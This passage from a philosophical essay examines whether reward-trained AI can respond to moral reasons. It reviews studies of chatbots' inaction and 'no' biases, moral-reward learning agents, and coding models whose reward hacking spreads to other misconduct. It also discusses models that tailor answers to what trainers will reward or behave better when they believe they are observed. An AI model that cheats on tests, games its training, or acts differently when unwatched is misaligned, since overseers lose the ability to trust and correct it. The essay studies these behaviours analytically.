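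In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with four language models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. They asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant in an experiment would.

In Study 1, the models and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine set self-interest against the common good, for example over whether to save water in a drought, and the models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 set a moral rule against cost-benefit reasoning, for example over assisted suicide. The models usually endorsed inaction in these dilemmas, and did so more often than people did. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models preferred inaction whether or not acting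 would break a moral rule, so strict rule-following can't explain the preference.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. A preference for altruism combined with a preference for inaction would produce this pattern, since both favor the same option when the altruistic choice is to do nothing and conflict when it is to act.

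In Study 2, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas and found a second bias, towards answering "no". 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you would leave the meeting to help, and the other asks whether you would stay rather than help. Someone who prefers inaction should answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Most of the models leaned towards "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could change even though the choice was the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

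Study 3 found both biases again with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. The models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, so wording affected even the least sensitive model about twice as much as it affected people.

### Tuning for chat

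Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One had only been trained to predict text, and Meta had tuned another for use as a chatbot. The third was Centaur, which was tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025). Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases and that the other two did not.

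Centaur's developers tuned it too, so tuning alone doesn't produce the biases. Something about tuning for chat probably does. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

However, the comparison covers only one family of models. Chat tuning usually combines training a model to imitate example answers with rewarding it for preferred ones, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects. A text-predicting model that answered almost at random would also show no bias, but it wouldn't be any better at moral reasoning.

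A likely explanation is that raters favoured cautious answers. People often ask chatbots about things they shouldn't do, and a good answer to such a question tends to advise against acting and often begins with "no". Training would then have rewarded saying "no", advising inaction and avoiding harm all at once. Nobody has confirmed this by examining the ratings behind these models, but a simple calculation shows how such training could produce a "no" bias.

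Suppose a model's probability of answering "no" depends on two learned weights, *a* for the word itself and *b* for avoiding harm:

*P*("no") = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bh*))

Here *h* is 1 if "no" is the answer that avoids harm and −1 if "yes" is. In training, *h* is always 1 because users ask questions like "Should I leave my dog in the hot car?" Only the sum of the two weights then affects the answers, so raters can't tell the following three models apart until someone asks "Should I take my dog out of the hot car?"

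| What training strengthened | "No" to leaving the dog in | "No" to taking the dog out |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm (*a* = 0, *b* = 3) | 95% | 5% |
| Both equally (*a* = 1.5, *b* = 1.5) | 95% | 50% |
| The word (*a* = 3, *b* = 0) | 95% | 95% |

The middle model has learned something about harm, but also about a feature that correlated with reward. Raters could have prevented this by grading answers to both kinds of question, because they would then have rewarded "no" only where it protected the dog.

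### Why similar answers can have different causes

Rewording a question doesn't change which option involves killing, so a person with a negative stored value for killing should give roughly the same answer to both versions. The human participants mostly did. Most of the models' answers shifted with the wording, which a value attached to the act can't explain. A person and a model may both answer "no" when asked whether to push a man off a bridge, but the person's answer could come from an aversion to pushing him and the model's from a tendency to say "no".

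The "no" bias is much better evidence for the objection than the omission bias is. Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and an adviser who knows little about a situation has good reason to be careful. A preference for inaction might therefore be a response to moral reasons, even if it is stronger than it should be. But no moral view makes it right to help a roommate when the question contains the word "leave" and wrong when it contains the word "stay".

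A defender of the parity reply can answer that wording influences people too. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the human tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. Nobody concludes from this that people can't respond to reasons. If some sensitivity to wording is compatible with moral sensitivity in people, finding it in a model isn't enough to rule out moral sensitivity in the model. This reply works against the objection that any effect of wording is disqualifying, but it doesn't help a model whose answers shift by 33.7 points when people's shift by 4.6.

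It is also unclear how general the "no" bias is. Braun gave five models yes-or-no questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. The published counts don't support this very well. A consistent model would answer "no" to either "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?", but not both, so it would give 3,394 "no" answers across the 3,394 pairs of questions. Four models gave between 2,374 and 2,712, so they leaned towards "yes". Only GPT-4o gave more than expected, with 3,453. Braun instead compared how often the models answered "no" to "Do you disagree?" with how often they rejected the statement when the question was neutral, although answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" means accepting the statement.

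### Newer models and a dying deer

Companies have since replaced the models that Cheung and colleagues tested. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test with 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car. In the first version, a friend is waiting for your word to euthanise it, and the question is whether you will have your friend do it. In the second, your friend is about to euthanise the deer, and the question is whether you will stop it. Answering "no" to both means letting the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, just because that is what happens if you do nothing.

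The table shows results for some of the 13 models. The figures after Gemma and Llama are the number of adjustable weights, in billions.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
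| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases that divided an AI panel imitating five schools of moral philosophy. On average, the eight models in their main test answered "no" to both in 30% of these cases and 17% of a random selection.

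Lee and colleagues treat answering "no" to both questions as omission bias, but a model that tended to answer "no" regardless of the question would score just as badly. Two more questions about the deer would distinguish between these explanations.

| What happens if you do nothing | Question | A model that prefers inaction | A model that prefers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deer suffers | Will you have your friend euthanise it? | No | No |
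| The deer dies | Will you stop your friend? | No | No |
| The deer suffers | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No |
| The deer dies | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No |

The test uses only the question types in the top two rows, so its scores may mix the two biases that Cheung and colleagues distinguished.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average rate of "no" to both from 30% to 14%. Consistency improved by only half as much, because "yes" to both rose from 6% to 14%. Asking for a general moral principle first also helped on average, although it made the smaller Llama model far worse. When models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, the rate of "no" to both rose to 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that commit to an answer early then rationalise an initial preference for inaction.

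Some models that reason before answering often recommend acting. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models for advice on the trolley problem 1,000 times each. The reasoning model o1-mini said "yes" to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 41.5% of the time. For pushing the man off the footbridge, the figures were 40.1% and zero. Tuning a model for chat therefore does not always produce a strong preference for inaction.

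### Separating the word from the judgment

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined the effect of wording in more detail, using 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials and ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models gave 1.35 million answers in all. Huang asked whether they approved of a course of action or opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first in the instructions. The basic measure is a difference between two probabilities:

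*d* = *P*(endorses the act when that takes a "yes") − *P*(endorses the act when that takes a "no")

A model unaffected by the wording would score 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it was far less likely to endorse an act when that meant answering "yes". Its average over both orders was −0.70, which measures its bias toward answering "no". The remaining −0.21 came from a bias toward whichever option was last. Allowing the model to reason moved its score 0.70 closer to 0. Claude Opus 5, a later model, showed only small effects of every kind when it reasoned as much as possible.

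Newer models were not always steadier. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one measurable bias of this sort. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no preference for either word but strongly preferred to give an affirmative verdict (0.42 on a scale that runs to 1), even when the answers were "A" and "B". This preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, indistinguishable from zero, when Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* had already found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

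Two of Huang's results favour the models. Wording had the most effect on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and little or no effect where it clearly favoured one answer. When models could answer in their own words, they gave a definite decision 97.5% of the time, and these decisions agreed well with their separate numerical ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87). Many of these models therefore seem to have a fairly stable view of each dilemma, which a forced "yes" or "no" can distort. The people who fired the replica gun were similar in one respect, since they too reacted to superficial features despite understanding the situation.

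A model that responds to reasons should keep its answer when a case is reworded and change it when the facts change enough, for instance if the deer turns out to be only stunned. Huang kept the facts of each story fixed, so the results provide little evidence about whether models can do the second. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 41% checked consistency and 33% examined how models weighed morally relevant features. Almost all used cases with the relevant facts already picked out, and only one made models find those facts in a raw stream of information. Noticing a moral problem that nobody has pointed out is half of moral sensitivity, and a system can do well on most of these tests without being able to do it.

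### The four questions about omission and wording

The reward probably came from people's ratings of chatbot answers. A rater who scores an answer as a whole rewards the word "no" along with the concern for the dog.

Huang's models gave much the same judgments in ratings and in free text, so models tuned this way have learned more than a set of habits, even though the tuning looks model-free. The agreement doesn't show that Huang's models reached those judgments by predicting harm.

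The text-predicting version of Llama showed neither bias, though it had learned from a vast amount of human writing. If that holds for other models, they don't simply copy omission bias from the people who wrote their training text, and the resemblance to humans appears only after tuning.

None of these tests offered the models a reward for the worse answer. But rewording the questions did separate the word "no", which probably correlates with reward, from the choice it had usually expressed. Most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested partly followed the word. In the newer models, reasoning before answering often weakened this effect, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favored one word over the other, "yes" or "no", even at the highest reasoning setting.

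## Trained systems when reward and moral reasons come apart

As long as dangerous requests contain the phrase "don't tell her", a model that refuses because of the phrase behaves just like one that refuses because of the danger. An experimenter can tell them apart by training a system where the rewarded act is also the one that moral reasons support, then testing whether it follows the reward or the reasons when they favor different acts. Rewording a dilemma does part of this because it separates the word "no" from the choice it usually expresses, but it doesn't reward the system for ignoring the reasons.

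An experimenter can separate reward from moral reasons in a system that is still learning by rewarding the morally worse act. A finished language model gets no reward, so the experimenter has to change the features that accompany the moral reason, for instance by describing a faulty heater without the phrase that usually signals the fault.

### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The effect of a reward is easiest to see in very small agents, because the experimenter writes the reward function and can inspect everything the agent learns. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) had pairs of such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate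 than if they both defect.

The agents were model-free learners. They saw only what each player had done in the previous round and stored a value for each move in each of those situations. A selfish agent learned from the game's payoffs. For the others, a moral reward replaced the payoff. One type received the two players' total payoff, another received 5 for every act of cooperation, and a third received a reward for equal shares:

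reward = 1 − |own payoff − partner's payoff| / (own payoff + partner's payoff)

| What happens | Agent's payoff | Total payoff | Reward for cooperating | Reward for equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Another type lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times.

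The selfish agents learned to defect against everyone. The agents rewarded for the total payoff, rewarded for cooperating, or penalized for betraying a cooperator had stopped defecting by the end of training, so selfish partners exploited them in every run. Two agents rewarded for equal shares ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, which is unsurprising because their reward is 1 whether both cooperate or both defect. They also exploited the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs, even though this earned them a reward of only 0.4. Tennant and colleagues attribute this exploitation to slow learning, since these agents moved towards cooperation when trained for longer.

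*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies that found a similar weakness in language models, where ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could leave models open to exploitation. When the small agents were exploited, they gave up only payoffs. For most of them payoffs did not count as reward, so they were not sacrificing reward for their principles. For the agent rewarded for cooperating, the moral act was always the rewarded act.

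For the selfish agent, reward and moral reasons favoured different actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal brings more reward, and selfish agents never ended up cooperating. In another game, the Stag Hunt, cooperating with a cooperator brings a reward of 5 and betraying one brings 4, so self-interest favours cooperation with a reliable partner. Selfish agents and most types of moral agent ended up cooperating in that game in more than 55% of runs. Someone who had watched only the Stag Hunt might have overestimated how willing selfish agents were to cooperate when betrayal brought more reward.

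The same problem affects *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), which found that certain moral agents could steer selfish ones towards cooperation. A selfish agent that starts cooperating has learned that cooperation brings it more reward, and would stop if it no longer did.

### What the cooperative agents had learned

Several moral rewards produced the same perfect cooperation, so the agents' behaviour doesn't show which reward trained them, but changing the game would. If mutual cooperation started to hurt both players and brought them a total of only 2, an agent that receives 5 for cooperating would keep cooperating.

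An agent whose reward is the total will stop eventually, but not at once. Say it has a stored value of 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and its partner keeps cooperating. Tennant and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01. If we ignore the value of future rounds, after *n* harmful rounds the value of cooperating is

*Q*(cooperate) = 2 + 4 × 0.99ⁿ

This falls below 5 only after 29 rounds. The agent's reward changes with the players' welfare, but its stored values change more slowly, as the child's did after the parents stopped punishing hitting.

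The experiments did not include such a change. Each pair of agents also learned from scratch, so no agent carried habits formed with one partner over to another. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) recommends measuring outcomes that the reward does not encode, to check whether agents have merely learned to score well. The agents rewarded for equal shares illustrate the need for this check, since they produced less equality than agents with other moral rewards.

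*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) separates reward from moral reasons in 98 trolley-style problems. An agent usually gets 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 1 for every step and loses 100 if it is harmed. These points don't depend on what happens to anyone else, and the point lost per step slightly discourages stopping to help.

A separate score measures how well the agent follows a ranked list of moral norms. In one problem, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can flip a switch to divert it towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander but saves the five. One norm forbids personally harming someone, and the other calls for as few deaths as possible. The higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200 and the lower-ranked one a weight of 1. The table gives the resulting scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

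| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Rosen and colleagues report that existing methods for training agents under safety constraints have serious limitations on these problems. Even a perfect score would show only that an agent followed the ranking its designers chose. The agent might have avoided pushing anyone because pushing would harm them or because the move carried a penalty.

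### Taking a moral reward somewhere new

Language models make it easier to test whether a rewarded disposition carries over, because they can play a game in words and then face a very different situation. Tennant and colleagues' review describes how researchers trained a language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma with moral rewards. What it learned carried over to four other two-player games. But the model also became more likely to use the words for its moves when answering unrelated questions with a similar format, so it had learned a feature of the exercise along with some of the moral policy.

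*Pedagogical Games* goes further by training a model only on numerical games with no moral language. The model's harmful acts in unrelated interactive settings fell by up to 35%, which is hard to explain as a habit of repeating particular words. However, the improvement appeared only after training on public goods games, in which group members decide how much to contribute to a common pot, and not after two-player games of reciprocity. The complexity of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

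The fact that training carries over to new cases isn't enough to show that a model is responding to good reasons. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one model towards utilitarian reasoning and another towards deontological reasoning, then tested both on unfamiliar dilemmas. The first model's score for utilitarian reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, and the second's score for deontological reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.66. The two theories often disagree about what to do, and when they do, they can't both be right. Each model learned a general way of reasoning, but the reward determined which one. In the experiments on moral strategies, people likewise came to rely more on whichever strategy the experimenters had arranged to succeed.

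### Cheating that spreads

The experiments so far rewarded behaviour that the trainers wanted. Companies also train models on coding tasks by rewarding programs that pass automatic tests. A model sometimes finds a way to pass the tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025, cited in *Conditional misalignment*, 2026) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks then behaved worse in other settings. The effect was weaker when the models were told during training that the cheating was acceptable.

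A stored value for cheating can't explain this result. Cheating earned reward with or without permission, so its value should have grown either way, and that value should not have affected conduct unrelated to code. Training must have changed something more general, and the change depended on what the cheating meant in context.

One explanation is that reward strengthens whatever in the model tends to produce the rewarded act. In human writing, people who cheat often do other bad things, while people who take a permitted shortcut usually don't. Suppose we treat the model's answers as evidence of what character it is playing, and start with a 10% probability that the character is a rule-breaker. A rule-breaker would take the shortcut 90% of the time. An honest character would take it 10% of the time without permission and 80% with permission.

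| Instruction in training | Probability of a rule-breaker after one shortcut |
|---|---|
| No permission | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50% |
| Permission | 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72) = 11% |

Training adjusts weights and does not literally apply Bayes' rule, so this illustrates only the logic. But it explains how a model could learn different lessons from the same act and the same reward, much as a child can learn different things from a treat depending on what she takes it to mean. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Conditional misalignment* also cites, fits this explanation because it connects the spread of misconduct to features inside a model that represent a persona.

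Giving a model permission to cheat during training may help less than it seems to. *Conditional misalignment* argues that common interventions can hide misconduct that still appears when the context contains certain triggers. A model that learned to cheat with permission might behave well in ordinary tests but badly whenever something in the context resembles its training.

The spread of misconduct is worrying for safety, but it complicates the objection to reward-trained AI. A program that cheats on a test has few surface features in common with a lie to a user. If rewarding the first makes the second more likely, the model probably represents something they share, such as dishonesty. That would be some evidence that the model can detect a morally relevant feature, but not that it counts the feature against an act. In this case, the training seems to have pushed it in the opposite direction.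 Semler's Aleks similarly noticed an injury without treating it as a reason.

### Models that reason about their own training

A model that knows it is in training can also consider how the training will change it. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* refers to evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions, which some models describe as their future selves.

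If a model chose an answer for its effect on a later model, that would count against the idea that these models have only stored values for acts, because the choice requires representing training as a process with consequences. It would not show that the model was responding to a moral reason, though. A model could protect any goal in this way, and having a goal is not a reason to think the goal is good.

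Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but expects its trainers to reward another, and it gives the answer they want. It could be protecting its honesty in the long run, because a low score for the honest answer might have made it less honest in future. It would then be like an employee who tells her boss what he wants to hear so that she can keep a job in which she is usually truthful. Or the model may have given the expected answer simply because such answers usually earn reward. Even if it wrote out the first explanation, the second could still be true, because written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused an answer.

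OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a related kind of reasoning, in which a model considers how its trainers or evaluators will judge it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model is supposed to refuse dangerous instructions. The model may correctly recognise that it is in an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards following instructions.

Such mistakes could provide a good test. A model that wrongly believes compliance will be rewarded is following what it takes the reward to be if it complies despite the danger, and following the moral reason if it refuses because of the danger. However, researchers would need to know what the model believed, and OpenAI found that elaborate metagaming sometimes made it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training or an evaluation at all.

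### A learner with explicit reasons

Training leaves a language model's reasons implicit, so it is hard to tell what the model is responding to. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, describes a learner that represents its reasons explicitly. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It may meet people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people who have fallen in and will drown unless it rescues them.

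The robot uses reward to learn its delivery task, but it uses a separate set of rules to decide its moral duties. Under one rule, if someone is in the water, the robot has a duty to rescue them. Under another, if someone is on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them off. If the robot can't fulfil both duties, a priority order determines which takes precedence. Other parts of the system then make the robot act on that decision. For example, a shield can remove moves that would push someone, while a separately trained network carries out rescues.

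The robot learns its rules from a moral judge. Suppose it passes a drowning person because it has no rule about people in the water. The judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds a rule to that effect. From a low score alone, the robot could have learned only that something had gone wrong. It might then have learned to avoid that stretch of the river or to deliver packages more slowly.

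In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) find two problems with treating rewards as reasons. An act usually has several reasons for and against it, whereas a reward function normally gives it one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it is doubtful that they can always be added up. In their example, someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the promise still explains why she should apologise. A single total would not preserve the promise as a separate consideration. Dargasz's robot, by contrast, keeps the outweighed rule, and its designers can see which rule took priority.

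The robot can also respond immediately when the facts change. Once nobody is in the water, it no longer has a duty to rescue, and it needs no new experience to register this. A rule it learned from one accident applies wherever the same fact recurs. In early tests with a simulated judge, the robot learned its duties from corrections and acted on them.

This is a clear form of reasons-responsiveness, but in a very small world. The designers decided which facts the robot could recognise, so it did not have to work out that a shape in the river was a person in trouble. The thesis also discusses how its framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. A rule triggered by a person in the water does not by itself distinguish a strong swimmer from a child, or one victim from five. The robot also accepts whatever reasons the judge gives it, so a prejudiced judge could teach it to rescue only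 certain people, and its decisions would be just as easy to explain.

### People who behave well when someone is watching

Knoks and Slavkovik compare two people who give money to Doctors Without Borders. One gives because people are dying, and the other because it makes her look good. Both do the same thing, but only the first responds to the situation in the right way. One could tell them apart by checking whether each still gives when the need is the same but nobody is watching.

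The second donor resembles a model that behaves well because it classifies its situation as an evaluation. Yet few people would say she cannot respond to moral reasons. She may know that people are dying, and would perhaps give in secret if the victims were her neighbours. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, reacting to a sufficient reason in a single possible situation is enough for reactivity, so a person can have the capacity and often fail to use it. Good behaviour that depends on an audience is therefore weaker evidence about which reasons a person or model can act on than about which ones they do act on.

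Removing the audience is harder with a model than with a human donor. A donor can usually tell whether she is alone, but a model may treat a real conversation as a test or a test as real use.

A model that behaves well in a test and badly outside it may not have been pretending during the test. The LessWrong post distinguishes between knowing the consequences of an act and giving them weight when acting. An agent that has spent a long time trying to get past an obstacle may take a step even though it can explain the damage that step would do. People who are intent on a goal do this too. To distinguish this from behaving well only when observed, researchers could keep the agent's beliefs about observation fixed and vary how long it had been working on the task. If misconduct increased with time on the task, beliefs about observation would not explain the increase.

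### The four questions about trained systems

Researchers calculated the small agents' reward from moves or payoffs. The coding models were rewarded for passing tests, which they could do without doing the work the tests were meant to check. Dargasz's robot got an ordinary reward for deliveries but learned its duties from corrections that named a reason.

The small agents stored values for moves and could not predict the effects of a change in the game. Language models learned something broader from reward. What they learned from cheating depended on whether they had permission to cheat, and it affected their behavior in other situations.

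The small agents started with every value at zero, while the language models started with what they had learned from human writing, which probably included the association between cheating and other misconduct. Dargasz's robot was already able to recognise the facts that would matter.

When betrayal earned more reward than cooperation, selfish agents betrayed everyone. The coding models cheated when cheating was rewarded. The model in *Pedagogical Games* did less harm in settings unlike those where it had earned its moral rewards. This is the most encouraging of these results, but even in the best case, about two-thirds of the harmful acts remained.

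## How far the parity reply goes

The table compares the main human and artificial cases by the four questions.

| Case | What served as reward | Kind of learning | What the learner brought | When reward and reason came apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults firing a fake gun | Probably punishment and victims' distress, years earlier | Stored values, perhaps with a reflex | Perhaps an unlearned dislike of distress | They showed stress, but most acted, knowing it was harmless |
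| Adults sparing a stranger shocks | The stranger's pain | A mixture of stored values and prediction | Concern for the stranger | Those avoiding harm largely lost their preference once the shocks stopped |
| Adults facing moral dilemmas | Outcomes they judged good or bad | Values for strategies as well as acts | Moral standards | Not tested |
| Adults learning a rule about dice | A computer's marks | A rule about spots | Concern for saving lives | About a third of choices followed the rule and saved fewer people |
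| Young children | Unknown, perhaps approval | More than stored values | Curiosity, trust, some readiness to cooperate | Most still helped at least some of the time |
| People with psychopathy | Praise and blame, perhaps with little effect from victims' distress | Possibly slow learning from punishment | Partly inherited callousness | Many know the rule but seem to give it less weight |
| People judging new trolley cases and rules | None required | Inference about people and rules | Long experience of both | Not tested |
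| Chat-tuned language models | Probably raters' scores | Tuning of a model that had learned from text | What human writing contains | Many answers followed the word "no" instead of the choice |
| Small game-playing agents | Payoffs or a moral formula | Stored values | Nothing | Selfish agents betrayed their partners |
| Language models rewarded for passing coding tests | Passing the tests | A general change in behaviour | What human writing contains | They cheated, and behaved worse elsewhere |

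In the dice experiment, the human case most like chatbot training, people based some of their answers on something that correlated with reward, much as many chat models do. In the other learning experiments with adults, participants learned mainly from outcomes they already cared about. Some of the difference between people and machines may therefore come from the reward signal rather than the learner.

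### A weak reply and a strong one

The weak form of the parity reply holds that a reward-shaped history does not by itself rule out responding to moral reasons.

1. Reward and punishment helped to shape the moral sensitivity of human adults.
2. Many of those adults can respond to moral reasons.
3. So a history of reward does not by itself prevent a learner from responding to moral reasons.
4. Reward training gives an AI system a history of this kind.
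5. So reward training does not by itself prevent the system from responding to moral reasons.

The strong form keeps the first two premises but continues differently.

6. Reward-trained AI systems acquire moral sensitivity in the same way as humans.
7. So reward-trained AI systems also come to respond to moral reasons.

People changed their moral ratings after seeing how 13 choices turned out, which is direct evidence that reward can shape moral judgment, as premise 1 requires. No study has shown that reward created the concern for others that those people started with, but premise 1 doesn't include that claim.

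Premise 2 is hard to deny, and the experiment in which the shocks stopped supports it. A critic could reject premise 2 and conclude that reward learning excuses humans and AI alike, but would then have to give up the claim that machines are worse off than people.

A narrower objection is more promising. Perhaps reward can refine moral sensitivity in a learner that already cares about others, but can't produce it in one that doesn't. Humans aren't a clear counterexample, because children may dislike other people's distress from the start. This objection is compatible with the weak form of the parity reply, because the problem is now what the learner lacked before training, not the reward. It clearly applies to the small game-playing agents. Whether it applies to a language model depends on whether learning from text gave the model anything that works like concern.

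The cases count against premise 6. Children and language models differ in what rewards them and in what they start with when they learn. Even a similar upbringing may affect two children very differently if a victim's tears trouble only one of them. Premise 6 is also not enough to establish the strong form's conclusion, because the same way of learning can succeed in some learners and fail in others.

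### Learning morality as part of general intelligence

Most philosophers who think machines could become morally sensitive defend a position between the two forms. Railton argues that moral sensitivity may grow out of the same learning that makes a system intelligent. If so, removing either would damage the other, whereas morality added to a finished intelligence as a separate part could be removed without making the system less capable.

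Railton's model for this is language. Artificial systems have learned grammar from large bodies of text without anyone programming the rules, and he suggests that similar general learning could find the morally relevant structure in human interaction, such as who is harming whom and who can be trusted. He imagines machines watching countless hours of behaviour and trying to predict the next instant, then the next second, then the next minute. Such a system could model people's feelings without reliving them, and give other people's goals weight for their own sake when choosing what to do.

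As with children, an AI's ability to model other people's goals doesn't explain why it would give those goals weight. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) cites the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Railton answers that although a manipulative person can be clever and do well, exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building one. For example, self-driving cars that pool their data will learn to drive safely faster than cars that each use their own data to gain an advantage.

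This gives a capable system a reason to cooperate with anyone who can help it learn, but not a reason to care about someone who has nothing to offer. Railton thinks that even superintelligent machines should see that humans are worth more as partners than as servants, but that depends on humans remaining useful to them.

Julia Haas, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from value instead of prediction in a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*. People usually divide the mind into reasoning and feeling. Haas adds a third function, assigning reward and value, which influences even where the eyes look. A mind can assign value to food or fire, and also to abstract things like equality and justice. If human morality rests on this ability, reinforcement learning, which already gives machines a version of it, might extend to moral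 questions.

Haas's proposal would explain how reward could help produce a moral capacity rather than just an imitation of one. But the ability to assign value does not determine what gets valued. Participants in the dice experiment, for example, assigned value to spots. Haas can accept this because her claim is about what machines could learn, and a system that can value the wrong thing has the sort of mind that could value the right one.

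### Whose values are they?

Critics often say that a machine can never be the author of its own values. Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, answers that this is an old problem about people, whose values also come at least partly from outside. The usual test is whether a person acts on values she endorses on reflection, but that endorsement may also come from outside. If a woman's parents taught her both to be honest and to admire honesty, her approval of her own honesty comes from them as much as the honesty does.

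Gogoshin's main example is Hal, an AI that has spent enough time with a man called Adam to predict most of his choices. Adam has to make an end-of-life decision for his father and can't bring himself to do it. Hal knows both men's values, so it can give good advice, although it may have no values of its own. Gogoshin adds that most human wrongdoing comes from weakness, selfishness and inattention rather than ignorance of what is right. A machine might be better than a person at following its own moral advice, and Gogoshin sees no reason yet to rule out such a machine as a future moral agent.

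Hal's consistency is less reassuring than it sounds, because if Hal reliably applied Adam's values, it would also apply his prejudices. Objecting when Adam was wrong would be a better sign that Hal had moral values of its own.

Véliz denies that an algorithm could do this. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on ads for payday loans. Such an algorithm never wonders whether it should prey on these people, and it can't quit. It has no desires of its own, so it can act only on somebody else's. In her view, nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons.

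Language models have made part of this out of date. They refuse some requests, and a user can change a model's answer by pointing out an overlooked fact. Véliz can reply that a model that refuses is still pursuing an aim its developers chose. Gogoshin's point about parents applies again, since a child can make an aim her own even if someone else chose it. But Véliz thinks making an aim one's own requires feeling. She imagines a moral zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, and says its goals would not be its own because it could not feel that it approved of them.

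### Does a moral reason have to be felt?

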